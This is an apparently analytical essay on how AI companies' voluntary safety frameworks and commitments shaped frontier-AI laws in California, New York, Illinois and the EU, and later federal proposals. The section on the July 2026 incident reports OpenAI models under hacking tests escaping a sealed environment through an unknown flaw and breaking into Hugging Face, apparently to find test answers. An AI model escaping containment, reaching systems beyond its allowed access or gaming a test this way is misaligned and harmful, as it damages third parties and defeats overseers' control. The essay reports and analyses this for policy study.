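Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited outsiders to look for dangers in the model. One group was the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. That team later became the independent organisation METR. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it could not do so effectively. The testers had only early versions and could not train them further, so they might have missed abilities that more work would have revealed.

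In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), and to report publicly on what the models could do and how they had tested them. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they came close to describing the commitments as anticipatory compliance themselves.

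Anthropic published the first frontier AI framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if tests showed that a model had passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If it could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies that have published such frameworks.

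At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made much the same promises to governments, and twenty companies eventually signed. They agreed to publish frameworks, to assess risks before releasing a model, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

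Anthropic was trying to shape the law. When it introduced the third version of its policy, it wrote that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform AI legislation (Anthropic, 2026). This was more than two years after the first version, and several laws had already passed, but the account fits how the policy worked, because a threshold with a required response is easy to turn into a legal rule.

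### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments. They broke the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in whatever each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple bottom with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

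A zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. Other scores were too generous. Most companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, in which case the promises may have changed little.

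Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

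The study graded companies' written commitments, so it can't show whether the companies kept them. Any young industry would also score badly compared with nuclear power. The study's findings on wording matter more for laws that rely on these documents. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and none scored 25 percent or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened from one version to the next with no clear explanation.

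The best-known weakening came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that if it stopped while others went on, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that the old promise had always had an escape clause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

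### What each law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

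New York followed it closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, so New York can tighten the law without new legislation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require companies to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

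The European Union's AI Act covers more models because its usual threshold is 10^25 operations. The Act states the duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

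The table draws on a comparison by METR, which, as an evaluator, has an interest in the subject.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Required and public | Required and public, in more detail | Required and public from 2028 | Required; regulator receives it, and the public gets a summary only where needed |
| Capability thresholds | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Company sets its own and justifies the remaining risk |
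| Outside testing of models | Optional; company reports how far it used outsiders | As in California | As in California | Required for new frontier models, unless similar to a model already judged safe |
| Yearly outside audit of compliance | Omitted | Omitted | Required from 2028 | Omitted |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | As in New York | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

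The code also recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. No other part of the European rules goes as far beyond what most developers had been doing. Illinois goes furthest on audits, but its auditors will check whether a company followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe. The auditors of Responsible Care did much the same for chemical companies, with no visible effect on pollution.

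### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

SB 53 leaves the content of the safety measures to the company and then holds the company to them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a research database, sets out the steps:

1. The company writes a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its security.
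2. It publishes the framework and must comply with it.
3. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outsiders played.
4. If it breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about whether it is complying, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

This is an unusually pure management-based rule, because it gives legal force to a company's own published policy. Before 2026, a company that ignored its policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for deceiving customers.

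The obvious way for a company to lower its legal risk is to promise less in its framework. It may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine for one violation is also only 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a far smaller share for the largest.

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. Its scaling policy, the one that did most to inspire the law, remains voluntary and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic was able to drop its promise to pause. The law would probably have allowed that change even in the compliance document, if Anthropic published an explanation.

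A dispute in February 2026 showed that a company's own wording can be hard to enforce. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this reading but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". To win such a case, the Attorney General would first have to prove what the company had meant.

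The more common criticism is that nobody outside the company has to check its claims. A developer can satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by stating that it used none. Senator Scott Wiener's draft of July 2025 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed them. Companies must still send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. A whistleblower can reveal a false statement, but only if they know it is false and are willing to say so.

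Defenders of SB 53 answer that the state did not yet know enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable case for a first step, but it depends on the quality of the evidence. If officials receive only what companies choose to measure, they may learn little about risks the companies have overlooked.

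### Where the terms came from

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that a law was necessary because some companies' reporting was not good enough. Legislators rarely state so plainly in a statute that they are building on what firms were already doing. But they credited the leading developers as a group, and others had the ideas before the companies did.

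Evaluators and academics had described most of these practices earlier. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with originating the approach. In May of that year, Schuett and colleagues had published *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of those experts, 98 percent agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and submit to outside audits. Anthropic contributed by putting a version of these practices into effect at a commercial company, which made it a usable model for legislators.

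The vetoed bill, SB 1047, is another source. Wiener introduced it in February 2024, after Anthropic's policy but before the Seoul commitments. It would have required written safety protocols, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September and then asked a group of experts for recommendations. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that the group reported in June 2025 and that he rewrote SB 53 around its proposals in July.

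The drafting record shows that the bill combined these sources. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprints a letter in which the bill's sponsors match its main provisions to the expert report and trace other parts to an academic index of AI developers' transparency. The sponsors also told legislators that the duties were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They wanted votes and had reason to make the bill sound undemanding, but arguments like this are how an early practice makes a rule easier to pass. The expert report may itself have carried company practice into the law. In its reply to the draft report, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations already reflected industry practice.

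In the same Senate document, Wiener's statement still refers to a "safety and security protocol", the term from SB 1047. The final text calls this a "frontier AI framework", which is closer to the companies' own language.

Company practice explains some parts of the law much better than others. The published framework and the capability thresholds trace clearly to Anthropic and METR. The law requires less outside testing than SB 1047 would have, and less than some companies had already done. Incident reporting draws little on developers' practice. The expert report recommended it, SB 1047 had included it, and Wang and colleagues found evidence that only two of the 16 White House signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government. Whistleblower protection also came from the vetoed bill and the expert report, and companies had not offered it in any of their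 joint commitments.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. OpenAI had lobbied against it, and the listed opponents included TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce. One trade group complained that the bill defined catastrophic risk too vaguely and would make companies plan for speculative misuse. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

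New York's law also became milder. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

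This pattern fits what experts had feared. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy specialists about regulatory capture. They worried mostly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned industry influence on academic research. These opinions predate the laws and can't show how much lobbying changed any bill. But a company that publishes the first framework does a good deal of agenda-setting, even if it doesn't intend to.

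People also move between the institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of California's expert group, now works at Anthropic. The notes to *Trust but Verify* show that another of its contributors has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and that one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. In a field with so few experts, companies and governments will often get their ideas from the same people, but a later job is not evidence that someone's earlier advice was biased.

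The companies probably influenced how demanding SB 53 is more than whether California legislated. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, so some law on frontier models was likely. After Newsom vetoed that bill, the companies' frameworks offered a milder alternative that the leading developers could already meet. Anthropic has the best claim of any single company to have supplied that alternative.

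The case that companies influenced the rules is weaker in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Negotiators agreed on these duties in December 2023, when Anthropic was the only developer with a framework; OpenAI's followed a few days later. Independent experts later drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. The code's requirement for a framework resembles company practice, and Anthropic sees a connection, as do Williams and Freund, but neither source cites a drafting record comparable to California's.

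### The escape of July 2026

The first serious test of SB 53 came about six months after it took effect. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected it to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible.

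OpenAI had no duty to report this under SB 53, according to KQED. The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not during a test designed to produce that behaviour. KQED takes this exception to apply here, but its wording is a little narrower, since OpenAI was testing hacking and not deception. The state might have argued that the incident counted, but would have had to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A coalition of state attorneys general turned to older laws, telling OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

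In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law the company had once opposed. It wanted the law to make companies monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the request might protect the public and also create a "moat" around established firms. OpenAI had just paid for such measures itself, so the request fits the theory that firms support regulation to raise their rivals' costs. It would also fit a company that was badly frightened, or one that expected new rules anyway and wanted to suggest them first.

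California's government went further than OpenAI had asked. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). That month he also signed a law setting up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, as Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks* reports.

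*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) then announced a set of recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set the basic standards, and outsiders would have to test models at every stage from training to release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

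These are proposals, and SB 53 is unchanged. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so whether they become law depends largely on the next governor and the legislature. But the proposals reject the central feature that SB 53 took from the companies, letting each developer set its own thresholds. They are closer to SB 1047 than to any company's framework.

### Who is supplying the next terms

The federal government has not yet passed a comparable law. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By late 2026 the heads of the leading developers were asking for much stricter rules.

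Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan would require far more of Anthropic than the company's own policy, which calls for outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. That gap is consistent with the company's argument in February that some safeguards make sense only if competitors adopt them too. Williams and Freund replied at the time that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

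Under a different proposal, made by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on 30 November, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

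Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models grew more dangerous. The objection looks strong. Both the proposed measure and the main criticism of it came from companies that the limit would bind, because they have most of the data needed to judge it.

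Members of Congress have not simply adopted the companies' terms. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

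The next table sets some of these ideas beside the closest thing that companies had already accepted voluntarily.

| Proposed rule | Closest voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Government approval before release (MONITOR Act) | The Seoul promise to hold back a model that breaches the company's own thresholds |
| Government evaluators inside companies (Amodei's outline and the SAFE AI Act) | Agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to let a federal institute test their models |
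| Legal limits on how fast capabilities grow (SAFE AI Act) | Anthropic's promise to pause, dropped in February 2026 |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions (SAFE AI Act) | Nothing comparable |
| Emergency shutdown on the state's orders (California's recommendations) | Nothing comparable |

In the first three rows, companies had accepted something similar but kept the decision for themselves, whereas the proposals would give it to the government. Amodei and the SAFE AI Act both call for evaluators inside companies, but the overlap does not show who borrowed from whom.

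David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion has some basis, because risk assessments and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small developer's budget, and a company with a big safety staff would adapt more easily. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would slow the company with the strongest model first. To prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, Sacks would also have to show that the rules would serve the industry at the public's expense. The specialists whom Wei and co-authors interviewed were more worried about companies that lobby for weak rules, and the changes to SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better evidence of that kind of influence.

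The companies also face legal risk if they try to slow down together without a law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

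The economists' case for letting competitors agree on pollution limits does not clearly apply to such a slowdown, because it depends on firms continuing to compete on their products, and slower development makes customers wait longer for better models. Companies face less legal risk when they ask for a statute, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition. The lawsuit therefore gives developers another reason to seek a binding rule instead of a voluntary agreement.
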